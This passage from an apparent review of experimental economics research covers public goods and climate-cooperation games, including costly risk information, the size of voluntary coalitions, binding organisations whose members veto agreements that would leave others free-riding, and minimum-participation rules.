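The cheap information cost 1 percent of a player's endowment and helped groups at almost every level of risk. At higher levels of risk, about 30 to 50 percent of players bought it. The expensive information cost as much as contributing, and few players bought it. Information is never worth that much to a selfish player, because someone who would otherwise always contribute can save at most the cost of contributing. Someone who would otherwise never contribute might gain more by making a decisive contribution, but if such gains were large and frequent, always contributing would already be worthwhile.

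The harm from expensive information depends partly on the model's crude rules. Buyers considered only whether the threshold was above or below four, not whether their own contribution was likely to be decisive. Even before subtracting the price of the information, they earned less than the best fixed choice would have earned them. Human buyers might use the information better, or they might use it badly, as in Deb and colleagues' experiment.

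*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which players know the threshold but must pay to learn the risk of loss, which can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Those who pay contribute only if the risk exceeds the level they tolerate. If they tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent, cheap information makes the population more cooperative. If they tolerate 60 or 80 percent, they usually learn that the risk is acceptable and contribute nothing, so cooperation falls below what it would be without information. In that case, raising the price of information increases cooperation, because fewer players find out that the risk is acceptable.

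Better information may also make no difference. Liao and Szkup (2026) studied a coordination game in which players choose what information to acquire before acting. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, neither the cost nor the precision of the information changes how often coordination fails.

Warnings can also spread from person to person. In a model by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, when players could pass what they had learned to their neighbours in a network, fewer paid for information but groups succeeded more often. Random errors in the messages did little damage because they erred in both directions. Deliberate falsehoods did more damage. In one version, 20 sources that always reported a threshold of zero cut the success rate from 81 to 12 percent. Twenty silent players who never contributed cut it only to 41 percent, so most of the further drop came from the false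 messages. False information reached 35 percent of the population when fewer than 5 percent had bought accurate information, but only 6 percent when more than 15 percent had. Success recovered after the false sources disappeared, but players in the model never learned to distrust a message. Real people might be less willing to believe the next warning after a false alarm or false reassurance.

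## How large voluntary coalitions become

In the experiments described so far, players could announce what they would give, but nothing made them keep their word. A binding agreement would solve that problem for the players who join it. But nobody can force a country to join, and outsiders benefit from whatever the members contribute. The value of a voluntary agreement therefore depends on how many players join and how much they must contribute.

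### Why theory predicts small coalitions

Suppose ten players each have an endowment of 1 and can give all or none of it to a common fund with a return of 0.3. They first decide separately whether to join a coalition. The members then make one decision that binds them all, while self-interested outsiders give nothing. If *k* members give, each receives 0.3 × *k*, and if they do not, each keeps 1. The coalition therefore gives only if

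*k* × return ≥ 1

Three members would finish with 0.9 each by giving, so they keep their money. Four would finish with 1.2 each, so they give.

| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | No outsiders | 30 |

A coalition of four is self-enforcing because no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). If one member leaves, the other three stop giving, and the leaver's payoff falls from 1.2 to 1. If a fifth player joins, that player's payoff falls from 2.2 to 1.5, because the other four would have given anyway. In the linear game, the only self-enforcing coalition that contributes anything has *k* members, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which *k* times the return is at least 1.

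A grand coalition of all ten players would raise each member's payoff from 1.2 to 3, but it would not last, because a player who left would earn 3.7. The other nine could threaten to stop giving if anyone left, but they would earn 2.7 each by continuing and only 1 by stopping, so the threat would not be credible.

The predicted coalition achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as cooperation becomes more valuable. When the return rises from 0.3 to 0.6, two members are enough to make giving worthwhile, so the stable coalition shrinks from four members to two. Its share of the possible gain falls from 40 percent (8 out of 20) to 20 percent (10 out of 50).

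In the early 1990s, economists applied these stability conditions from cartel theory to treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. They also showed that payments between countries could enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only if countries could commit themselves in some way.

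### Higher returns and larger coalitions

In *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, Burger and Kolstad (2008) tested the linear prediction with 80 students in Santa Barbara, in eight sessions of ten. The students played 20 rounds of each version of the game, and in each round could give all or none of their 16 tokens. In the coalition versions, they first chose whether to join, and the members then decided by majority vote whether all of them would give. The return was 0.3 in half the sessions and 0.6 in the other half.

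Burger and Kolstad also ran a version with uncertain benefits. The fund had a one-in-three chance of paying nothing, and otherwise paid one and a half times the usual return. Players learned the return after the coalition formed but before anyone decided whether to give. Since only the higher return matters for that decision, the predicted coalition size falls from four to three in sessions where the usual return was low.

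| Usual return | Predicted size | Average size | Predicted size, uncertain benefit | Average size, uncertain benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.50 | 3 | 3.45 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.06 | 2 | 5.05 |

The prediction is roughly right for the low return, although an average of 3.5 means that some coalitions were too small for giving to be profitable. For the high return, coalitions grew when the theory predicted they would shrink, and the difference is statistically significant despite the small number of sessions (p = 0.03).

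It is less clear whether coalitions increased giving. On average, players gave 41 percent of their tokens without a coalition stage and 48 percent with one, but the order of the games affects this comparison. In the six sessions that began with the ordinary games, they gave 45 percent without a coalition stage and 47 percent with one. In the two that began with the coalition games, the figures were 29 and 52 percent. Giving usually declines with experience, so the six sessions probably understate the benefit of coalitions and the other two probably overstate it.

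Uncertainty barely changed the size of coalitions. It lowered giving in the coalition games from 48 to 42 percent, but this is weak evidence that it harmed cooperation, because in about a third of the rounds players knew that the fund would pay nothing and had no reason to give. If they gave nothing in those rounds, they gave about 62 percent in the others. In the ordinary game, where players decided before knowing whether the fund would pay, uncertainty lowered giving only from 41 to 39 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

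Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025), in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, propose a reason why a higher return would attract more members. They suggest that players care about the lowest earner in the group as well as themselves, and differ in how much weight they put on their own earnings. A player counts giving one unit as a loss equal to that weight, but the contribution raises everyone's earnings, including the lowest earner's, by the return. A player therefore joins, and votes to give, if the weight is no greater than the return.

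If these weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Ball and colleagues assume, about three players in ten should join at a return of 0.3 and six at 0.6. This is much closer to Burger and Kolstad's results than the standard prediction of four and two. Ball and colleagues also found in their own experiments that coalitions were larger when the return was higher, and that the chance to form one raised contributions. In their model, a coalition brings together people who are already willing to give, rather than making selfish people generous. Members know how many have joined before they vote, so none of them risks being the only one to give.

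### Asking less of members

A modest agreement might attract more members than a demanding one and so achieve more in total. Finus and Maus proposed this in a 2008 theoretical paper, and Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested it with 500 students in Magdeburg in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010). They ran five versions of the game, each with ten groups of ten players. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and each player could give between 0 and 100 points per round.

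payoff = 10 × (sum of all gifts) − (own gift)²

Each extra point a player gives costs them more than the last. A self-interested player gives 5 points, since a sixth would cost 11 and return only 10. The group does best if everyone gives 50, which raises each player's payoff to 2,500, from 475 when everyone gives 5.

Under the demanding agreement, each coalition member had to give 5 points for every member, the amount that maximises the members' joint payoff. Under the modest agreement, each had to give half as much. In theory, the demanding agreement attracts three members and the modest one six. Each member would give 15 points in either case, so the modest agreement should raise more in total.

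In a third coalition version, each member proposed a minimum gift after learning how many had joined, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. The last version used the same rule but required all ten players to take part.

| Version | Predicted members | Average members | Predicted average gift | Actual average gift | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | None | None | 5 | 12.3 | 905 |
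| Demanding agreement | 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 12.1 | 959 |
| Modest agreement | 6 | 3.2 | 11 | 8.5 | 727 |
| Members set the minimum | Several sizes possible | 5.1 | Several levels possible | 14.8 | 1,060 |
| All ten set the minimum | 10 | 10 | 50 | 22.1 | 1,419 |

The modest agreement attracted no more members than the demanding one, and groups gave less under it than with no agreement. One possible reason is that players gained very little by joining. If outsiders gave 5 points each, a fourth player would raise their own payoff from 550 to 600 by joining, a gain worth €0.50 if that round counted for payment. A sixth player would gain half as much. An outsider who gave only 5 points also earned more than the members of any coalition of three or more, and some players may have disliked this enough to forgo the small gain from joining.

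The rules also exaggerated the harm from a modest agreement. Members had to give exactly the required amount, which was 7.5 points each in a coalition of three. Players without any agreement gave 12.3 on average, so the requirement probably kept some members from giving as much as they wanted. Real treaties usually let countries do more than they promised. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that lower demands did not attract members than it is evidence that modest agreements are worse than none.

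The demanding agreement attracted about as many members as predicted, but it did not raise average giving, because players without a coalition gave much more than theory predicts. It did raise giving in later rounds. Average gifts without a coalition fell from 15.7 points in the first five rounds to 8.9 in the last five, while gifts under the demanding agreement fell only from 13.3 to 10.9. The theory may therefore describe experienced players better than new ones.

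### Letting members set the terms

More players joined when the members set the minimum themselves. Joining under this rule committed them to little, because they could see how many others had joined before proposing a minimum. They were less likely to join after a round in which the minimum had been high for the coalition's size. Members gave 83 percent of the amount that would have maximised their joint payoff, but the minimum fell by about 7 percentage points relative to that amount with each extra member. Larger coalitions are more likely to include someone who proposes a low minimum, and one such member is enough to lower it for everyone.

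Groups whose members set the minimum gave more than groups with no coalition, but the evidence is modest. A test that counts each group once gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Dannenberg and colleagues report regressions with a much stronger result, but these do not account for how members of the same group influence one another.

When all ten players had to take part, average gifts rose from 16.8 points in the first five rounds to 27.5 in the last five, and some groups reached the ideal of 50. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude in the published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), that voluntary coalitions are less effective because of a trade-off between participation and commitment. Changing the voting rule does not seem to remove this trade-off. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (Dannenberg,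 2012) compared unanimity, simple majority and supermajority rules, and found that the rule affected the coalition's size and what it required of members, but not players' overall welfare.

Some agreements encourage wide participation by taking effect only if enough players join or if all prospective members vote for them. But players may still object to free riders, who benefit without contributing. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, players often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have been profitable but would have let some players free-ride.

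Full participation achieves little if each member can choose an easy target. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested this with 371 people in Singapore, in groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 points per unit unless a disaster wiped out that player's earnings for the round. The risk of disaster was the square of the group's total output divided by 100, so a group total of 50 units carried a 25 percent risk.

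The group does best if each player produces about 19 units, which leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster. Self-interested players produce about 26 each and face a 60 percent risk. In some versions, players proposed limits for themselves, voted on the whole set of pledges, and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. In half of these versions, members who exceeded their own limit paid a penalty. Most players joined and kept their pledges, but the limits they pledged were too high to reduce output, even with a penalty.

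The penalty could not solve this problem, because a player could avoid it by pledging a high limit or staying out. In Dannenberg and colleagues' game, by contrast, members who proposed a higher minimum could also raise what everyone else had to give. Del Ponte and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels in which players contributed more under a single commitment for the whole group than under individual pledges, even though the players were unequal.

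### Benefits for members, and for outsiders

Another way to attract members is to make membership profitable. Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni (2017), in *Luring others into climate action*, tested this in a game with a known threshold, played by 434 students in Milan in groups of seven. Each player divided 50 units between two projects. Each unit put into the first project earned the investor 10 but cost every player in the group 1. Each unit put into the second, "clean" project earned the investor 6 and cost nobody anything. Unless the group put at least 245 of its 350 units into the clean project, every player faced a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

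Players could first join a coalition whose members had to put a fixed amount into the clean project. If all seven joined, each had to invest 35 units, which was just enough to reach the threshold. If only two joined, each had to invest 45, and the other five needed to invest an average of 31 each for the group to reach the threshold. These outsiders chose freely after seeing how many had joined. In some versions, each member also raised the return on the clean project by 2 or 7 percent, as if the coalition had developed better technology. This benefit went either to members only or to everyone.

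The grand coalition of all seven players is stable only when the larger technology benefit goes to members alone. Suppose one member leaves, then invests just enough in the clean project for the group to reach the threshold. Without a technology benefit, the leaver's payoff rises from 255 to 303. If only members receive the larger benefit, it falls from 358 to 303. If everyone receives it, the payoff rises slightly, from 358 to 361.

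| Version | Predicted members | Average members | Groups that reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | None | None | 11% |
| Coalition without technology benefit | 2 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Small benefit for members only | 2 | 2.5 | 19% |
| Small benefit for everyone | 2 | 1.8 | 32% |
| Large benefit for members only | 7 | 4.3 | 44% |
| Large benefit for everyone | 2 | 2.5 | 41% |

The theory predicted the size of the small coalitions well but greatly overestimated the large one. Players had a selfish reason to form a grand coalition, yet on average nearly three in seven stayed out. Burger and Kolstad's players deviated in the opposite direction, joining when it was against their self-interest. In both experiments, people responded to the benefits of cooperation, but more gradually than the theory implies.

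A coalition on its own did little to help groups reach the threshold. Sharing the small benefit with everyone made the coalition somewhat smaller but encouraged outsiders to invest more in the clean project, and the success rate rose from 19 to 32 percent. With the large benefit, sharing reduced the coalition much more, from 4.3 members to 2.5, and did not improve the success rate. Bosetti and colleagues treated every group in every round as a separate observation, although the same students played eight rounds in reshuffled groups. The smaller differences are therefore less certain than their tests suggest.

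An agreement can also make membership more attractive by penalising outsiders, for example through trade, but the cost of the penalties may cancel the benefit. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, found that such a club increased cooperation but not the players' overall gain.

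## Organisations that bind their own members

Players who join a coalition may resent outsiders who benefit without contributing. Kosfeld and colleagues designed a game in which members can act on that resentment. Players first say whether they are willing to bind themselves. Once they know how many others are willing, any willing player can veto the agreement. About three-quarters of the agreements that players made included everyone, but players also vetoed many smaller agreements that would have earned every member more money than no agreement.

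The game grew out of a theoretical model by Okada (1993), who asked in *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements* whether self-interested people would freely create an agency to enforce cooperation among themselves. Sceptics since the 1930s had argued that they would not, as Okada explains in a later review. Such an agency benefits even people who refuse to submit to it, so each person would rather let the others submit. In the 1993 model, members also bargain over how severely the agency should punish them, whereas Kosfeld and colleagues fixed the punishment in advance.

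### Declaring, voting and contributing

Four players have 20 points each and play the linear public goods game, with a return of either 0.4 or 0.65. In the first stage, they decide simultaneously whether they are willing to join an organisation whose members must contribute all 20 points. In the second stage, all four learn how many are willing, and the willing players vote on whether to form the organisation. It forms only if they all vote yes. Unwilling players cannot vote or join later in the round.

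In the third stage, each member gives their 20 points, and the members share a fixed cost of 2 points for running the organisation. Outsiders give any amount they like and pay none of the cost. If the vote fails, nobody pays the cost and all four players choose freely how much to give.

In the theoretical version, the organisation fines members who hold back points. At a return of 0.4, a player who keeps a point gains 0.6, so any larger fine is enough to deter this. To keep the experiment simple, the software contributed members' points automatically. Kosfeld and colleagues also tested a version with 52 other people in which members chose for themselves and paid a fine if they held anything back. Those groups learned more slowly but showed no other significant differences.

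### The smallest profitable organisation

An organisation is profitable if its members earn more than the 20 points they would have if nobody gave anything. With *s* members, a return of *a*, an endowment of *w*, a shared cost of *c* and outsiders who give nothing, the condition is

*a* × *s* × *w* − *c*/*s* > *w*

| Members | Each member, return 0.4 | Each outsider, return 0.4 | Each member, return 0.65 | Each outsider, return 0.65 |
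|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.33 | 44 | 38.33 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.50 | No outsiders | 51.50 | No outsiders |

At the lower return, three members put 60 points into the fund. Each gets back 24 and pays 0.67 towards the cost, which leaves 23.33. Two members would finish with 15 each, so three is the smallest profitable size. At the higher return, the smallest profitable size is two.

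Players who care only about money should form an organisation of exactly this size, for the same reason as in a coalition without a vote. At the lower return, a player who withdraws from an organisation of four earns 44 instead of 31.50, because the other three still gain by going ahead. If a second player withdrew, the remaining two would vote no and everyone would finish with 20.

But the vote makes other outcomes possible. Because a single no blocks the organisation, a player who expects someone else to vote no loses nothing by doing the same. Three willing players might therefore all reject a three-member organisation, and if everyone expects that, all four will join. Players might also reject organisations of every size. At the lower return, an organisation of three, one of four and none at all are all possible equilibria. Kosfeld and colleagues single out the organisation of three because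 it is the only equilibrium in which no player is ever indifferent between two choices. A selfish player's threat to reject it is also hard to believe, since voting yes to a profitable organisation never earns less than voting no and sometimes earns more.

Players who accept this prediction must still agree on who stays out, which earns 20.67 points more per round than being a member. If they cannot agree, they may end up in an equilibrium in which each player decides at random whether to join. The payoffs in the table imply that, at the lower return, each player would then be willing to join 44 percent of the time and an organisation would form in 23 percent of rounds. At the higher return, these figures would be 36 and 45 percent. In Okada's 1993 model, the chance that any one person takes part falls towards zero as the group grows.

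### Players who dislike being worse off

The members of a three-player organisation earn more than they would without it, but they also watch someone else earn far more by refusing to help. To work out how this might affect their votes, Kosfeld and colleagues used a model of inequality aversion that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In this model, players care about their own payoff but lose some satisfaction for every point by which others are ahead of them, and usually less for every point by which others are behind. For player *i* in a group of *n*,

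*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *α*ᵢ/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ, 0) − *β*ᵢ/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ, 0)

Here *u* is a player's payoff in points, *U* is the player's satisfaction, and each sum runs over all the other players *j*. *α* measures how much a player minds earning less than others, and *β* how much the player minds earning more.

At a return of 0.4, each member of a three-player organisation earns the same as the other two members and 20.67 points less than the outsider. The member's satisfaction is 23.33 − *α* × 20.67/3, which is less than 20 if *α* is above 0.48. A player with an *α* above this level would rather have no organisation than one with a free rider.

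Two such players are enough to make the grand coalition stable. If any player drops out, at least one of the two remains among the willing players and votes no, so the dropout earns 20 instead of 31.50. Organisations of one or two members are unprofitable, so the grand coalition is then the only organisation that can form. However, the group may end up with no organisation if players expect one another to vote no.

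At a return of 0.65, each member loses 18.33 points if a three-player organisation is rejected, instead of 3.33 at the lower return, while the gap between members and the outsider stays the same. Only players with an *α* above 2.66 would reject it. (Kosfeld and colleagues report 2.23, but their formula gives that value for a return of 0.6.) Inequality aversion therefore predicts that fewer players will reject an organisation when cooperation is more valuable.

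The other number, *β*, matters mainly to outsiders. At the lower return, a lone outsider who gives one point loses 0.6 points and reduces their lead over each member by one point, which is worthwhile if *β* is above 0.6. At the higher return, a *β* above 0.35 is enough. According to an earlier version of the paper by Kosfeld and colleagues, when an organisation existed, outsiders gave an average of 5.4 of their 20 points at the lower return and 10.1 at the higher one.

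### How players voted

The experiment took place in Amsterdam. At each return, 11 groups of four played the game with an organisation, and 9 or 10 control groups played without one. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds.

At least one player was willing to join an organisation in every round at the lower return and in 98 percent of rounds at the higher one. An organisation then formed in 43 percent of these rounds at the lower return and 61 percent at the higher one, but with so few groups this difference could easily be due to chance. Of the organisations that formed, 83 percent at the lower return and 68 percent at the higher one included all four players. Almost none were too small to be profitable, so the theory predicted the minimum size well but not the typical size.

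The votes explain why so few organisations left anyone out.

| Willing players | Organisation formed, return 0.4 | Organisation formed, return 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% of 7 cases | 28% of 18 cases |
| 2 | 3% of 34 cases | 38% of 40 cases |
| 3 | 23% of 65 cases | 37% of 59 cases |
| 4 | 69% of 114 cases | 91% of 99 cases |

At the lower return, three willing players went ahead only 23 percent of the time, although the organisation was profitable for all of them. At the higher return, where the organisation would have nearly doubled the 20 points they could expect if nobody gave, they went ahead 37 percent of the time. The rise fits the prediction that vetoes are rarer when they forfeit larger gains, but the evidence is weak, with a p-value of about 0.1 even if every vote is treated as independent.

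Players' expectations also make it unlikely that they ended up in the grand coalition by mistake, with too many of them volunteering for an organisation meant for two or three. Kosfeld and colleagues paid players for accurately predicting how many would be willing to join. On average, volunteers put the chance that all four would be willing at 65 percent at the lower return and 61 percent at the higher one. They put the chance of the smallest profitable size at only 22 and 12 percent, respectively.

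Groups also learned to form full organisations, or grand coalitions. At the lower return, groups with four willing players formed one 94 percent of the time in the last five rounds. The number of grand coalitions rose during the game at both returns, while the number of smaller organisations did not change significantly.

### Contributions with and without organisations

The option to form an organisation more than doubled average contributions at the lower return (p < 0.01). At the higher return, players already contributed a lot without one, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.48).

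| Average gift, of 20 points | Return 0.4, organisation possible | Return 0.4, control | Return 0.65, organisation possible | Return 0.65, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 9.8 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Last round | 11.0 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| All rounds | 10.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 12.4 |

The benefit came late because groups needed time to agree while giving in the control groups was declining. Average gifts peaked near the end, at 15.3 points with the lower return and 17 with the higher one. Organisations would probably have had a larger advantage in a longer game and might have had none in a short one.

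Failing to agree on an organisation may also have reduced contributions. At the higher return, players gave 8.5 points on average in rounds without an organisation, compared with 12.4 in the control groups (p = 0.07). Players may have given less because the failure annoyed them, or organisations may have tended to fail in groups that were already less cooperative. At the lower return, the averages were 4.2 and 5.0, a difference too small to mean much.

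### Why players vetoed partial organisations

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the vetoes to fairness, but a selfish player could also have had a reason to vote no, because the groups stayed together and a veto might persuade the outsider to join in the next round. At the lower return, each willing player loses 3.33 points from a veto, but earns 8.17 points more per round in a full organisation than in one with three members. The gain therefore exceeds the loss if the fourth player joins for a single round. At the higher return, the fourth player has to join for two rounds.

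Some groups did use vetoes in this way. The earlier version of the paper describes four groups that usually formed full organisations. In each, one player withdrew at least once, and the other three then rejected a three-member organisation and gave much less. In three groups, the player who had withdrawn came back in the next round. In the fourth, the first withdrawal came in the last round, and the other three still voted no. Anger or a concern for fairness can explain that vote, but a wish to influence later rounds cannot, because there were none. This is only one case, though, and Kosfeld and colleagues picked the four groups as illustrations.

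Future rounds mattered to some players. At the higher return, all 11 groups had an organisation in round 19, but only six did in round 20, and the number of grand coalitions fell from six to three.

Better evidence comes from individual voting records. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the experiment with a return of 0.6, and their 14 groups of four behaved much as the groups in Amsterdam had. Groups went ahead 44 percent of the time when three players were willing and 61 percent of the time when all four were. Across groups of all sizes, about 20 percent of players voted against every organisation that would have left out at most a quarter of the group. These players almost always voted yes when everyone was willing, so they did not object to binding themselves. Most of the others would tolerate a free rider.

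This pattern seems to reflect differences in personal values more than strategy, because everyone had the same incentive to discipline outsiders. Detemple and Kosfeld estimate that the share of people who always voted no is similar to the share of people in earlier experiments whose measured dislike of inequality was strong enough to make them vote no. But they are cautious about this explanation, because vetoes did not become significantly rarer in groups of eight and twelve, where leaving out one player creates less inequality. An experiment in which players met only once would test it more directly, because they would have no reason to discipline an outsider.

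Kosfeld and colleagues compare the vetoes to the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. After the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the treaty would succeed without it. The comparison is suggestive, but the minister may have doubted that the treaty could achieve much without such a large emitter. Players in the game vetoed three-member organisations even though three members were enough to make the organisation worthwhile.

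### Whether fairness helped

Kosfeld and colleagues describe fairness as both good and bad news because it leads to larger organisations but also makes failure more likely. At the lower return, players vetoed a profitable three-member organisation in 50 of 220 rounds. If they had accepted all of these and the outsiders had given nothing, the groups would have achieved about 11 percentage points more of the possible gain from cooperation. At the higher return, accepting every profitable organisation that left someone out would have added about 6 percentage points.

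But this calculation assumes that as many players would have volunteered if they had known that the others would go ahead without them. Suppose that three players are willing to join, the fourth is deciding, and nobody gives anything without an organisation. At the lower return, a fourth player who joins has a 69 percent chance of earning 31.50 points instead of 20, or 28.0 on average. A player who stays out has a 23 percent chance of earning 44 instead of 20, or 25.5 on average. Joining is better only because the other three would probably vote no without the fourth. If they always voted yes, staying out would earn 44. At the higher return, joining earns 48.6 points on average and staying out earns 34.5, but staying out would earn 59 if the others always voted yes.

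The overall effect of fairness therefore depends on what selfish players would have achieved. They would form the smallest profitable organisation every round if they could agree each time on who would stay out, but otherwise they might join at random. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the payoffs, and the other rows are the results that groups achieved.

| | Share of possible gain, return 0.4 | Share of possible gain, return 0.65 |
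|---|---|---|
| Selfish players who agree on who stays out | 71% | 48% |
| Selfish players who join at random | 18% | 25% |
| Actual groups, organisation possible | 51% | 70% |
| Same groups, last six rounds | 62% | 77% |
| Control groups | 25% | 62% |

At the higher return, real groups did better than selfish players would have done in either case. At the lower return, even in the last six rounds, they did worse than selfish players who could agree on who stays out. But four players who cannot talk would find it hard to agree on who gets an extra 20.67 points, unless they learned to take turns. The fair rule, that everyone joins or nobody does, is simpler, and groups of four could learn it within a few rounds.

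That rule works only if vetoes bring outsiders in. In the groups of four in Detemple and Kosfeld's *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation* (2023), 45 percent of players who had stayed out joined in the round after a veto, though some might have joined anyway. Detemple and Kosfeld call social preferences "a double-edged sword" because outsiders joined less often in groups of eight and twelve, and few organisations formed.

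## Larger groups, voting rules and compliance

The rule that everyone joins or nobody does worked fairly well in groups of four, but most agreements between countries involve many more parties. Detemple and Kosfeld therefore ran the binding-organisation game with groups of four, eight and twelve.

### From four players to twelve

The 308 students took part online from Frankfurt in 14 groups of four, 15 of eight and 11 of twelve. Each player had 10 points per round for 20 rounds, and each member of an organisation paid 1 point towards running it. A point given was worth 2.4 points to the whole group whatever its size, so the return to each player fell as the group grew. (The printed instructions give a return of 0.15 for groups of twelve, but 2.4 divided by 12 is 0.2, so this is probably a misprint.)

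Under this design, an organisation that includes a given share of the players is equally profitable at every group size. For example, when three-quarters of the group join and the rest give nothing, each member earns 17 points and each outsider 28, compared with 10 if nobody gives. Players who cared only about money would have formed organisations of half the group in all three versions.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
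|---|---|---|---|
| Return to each player | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Smallest profitable organisation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rounds in which an organisation formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average gift, of 10 points | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Attempts in which everyone was willing | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Success rate of those attempts | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Attempts in which at least 75%, but not all, were willing | 27% | 32% | 43% |
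| Success rate of those attempts | 44% | 11% | 13% |

Organisations formed less often with eight players than with four, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Practice did not reverse this decline. In the last ten rounds, organisations formed 43, 17 and 15 percent of the time.

Players contributed about 9 points on average at every group size when an organisation formed. When none formed, they contributed 3.7 points in groups of four, 2.2 in groups of eight and 1.6 in groups of twelve. The lower return probably explains part of this decline, and repeated failures may also have discouraged players. Detemple and Kosfeld had no control groups without the option to organise, so their experiment cannot show whether that option raised contributions in the larger groups.

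### How a few vetoes stop most agreements

The players who always vetoed nearly complete organisations, about one in five, were as common in large groups as in small ones, but a large group is more likely to include at least one. If each player has a 20 percent chance of being such a person, the probability that a group of *n* contains at least one is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

This gives an expected share of groups with at least one such player of 59 percent for groups of four, 83 percent for eight and 93 percent for twelve. Among groups that had voted on a nearly complete organisation, Detemple and Kosfeld found that 42, 77 and 90 percent had at least one. The observed figures are lower partly because some players never voted on such an organisation, so it is unknown how they would have voted.

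Unanimity is hard to reach even when most volunteers approve. The next table covers the cases where only one player was unwilling and compares the results with a calculation that treats each vote as independent.

| | 3 of 4 willing | 7 of 8 willing | 11 of 12 willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who voted yes | 76% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that all would vote yes | 44% | 8% | 31% |
| Organisations that formed | 44% | 12% | 28% |

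When there were eleven volunteers and 90 percent of them had to approve, an organisation formed less than a third of the time. Each of the eleven would have earned 21 points as a member, but could expect only 10 if they rejected the organisation and nobody contributed.

In small groups, vetoes were useful when they persuaded outsiders to join. But only 28 percent of outsiders in the larger groups joined in the round after a veto, compared with 45 percent in groups of four. Detemple and Kosfeld attribute the shortage of complete organisations to these reluctant outsiders, but a complete organisation also requires the existing volunteers to volunteer again. In groups of eight, 89 percent of them did so after a veto. If players decide independently, all seven members of a vetoed organisation volunteer again about 44 percent of the time, and the outsider joins them only 12 percent of the time.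 The equivalent figure for a complete organisation in groups of four is 29 percent. If outsiders in groups of eight had joined as often as those in groups of four, the figure for groups of eight would still have been only 20 percent.

Majority voting would make vetoes much less of a problem. If a fifth of volunteers always vote no, all members of a group of eleven will agree only 9 percent of the time, but at least eight will agree 84 percent of the time. Detemple and Kosfeld doubt that this would solve the problem, because binding the members who voted no requires an authority that many groups lack. Volunteers could accept majority voting when they sign up, but people who dislike free riders might then refuse to volunteer. Majority voting may not leave players better off overall either, since Dannenberg found that the voting rule made no difference to their overall welfare.

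### Requiring a minimum number of members

An agreement can instead specify in advance how many players must join before it takes effect. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested three such rules with 196 students in Hamburg. The students played ten rounds in groups of four, with 20 points each per round and a return of 0.4. If the agreement took effect, everyone who had joined had to give all 20 points, with no later vote.

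| Players who must join | Agreements of four | Agreements of three | Rounds with an agreement | Average gift, of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | None | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then at least three if that fails | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

Lowering the requirement to three did not produce more agreements, because it made players less willing to join. When the other three join, a player who refuses earns 20 points instead of 32 under the strict rule, but 44 under the looser rule, because the agreement goes ahead without that player. If players decided independently, the results imply that about 87 percent joined under the strict rule and about 57 percent under the looser one.

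Even free riders did not benefit from the looser rule. Players who stayed out under it earned an average of 27.1 points, slightly less than the 28.2 the average player earned under the strict rule. An outsider did very well when the other three joined, but this did not happen often enough to raise the outsiders' average above 28.2.

The rule with a second attempt tests a practical weakness of strict requirements. Countries that fail to reach full participation can always negotiate a smaller treaty, and a country that expects this has less reason to join the first one. Complete agreements were less common when groups had a second attempt, but the smaller agreements made up for most of the loss. Average gifts did not differ significantly from those under the strict rule (p = 0.43).

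Gerber and colleagues infer from the many three-member agreements that most players tolerate a free rider. However, these players had to commit before knowing how many others would join, and could not veto an incomplete agreement afterwards. They were also less likely to join again after a three-member agreement. Gerber and colleagues classified 25 percent of players under the looser rule, and 31 percent under the rule with a second attempt, as strongly disliking earning less than others. Both shares are somewhat larger than the fifth of players who always cast vetoes in Frankfurt.

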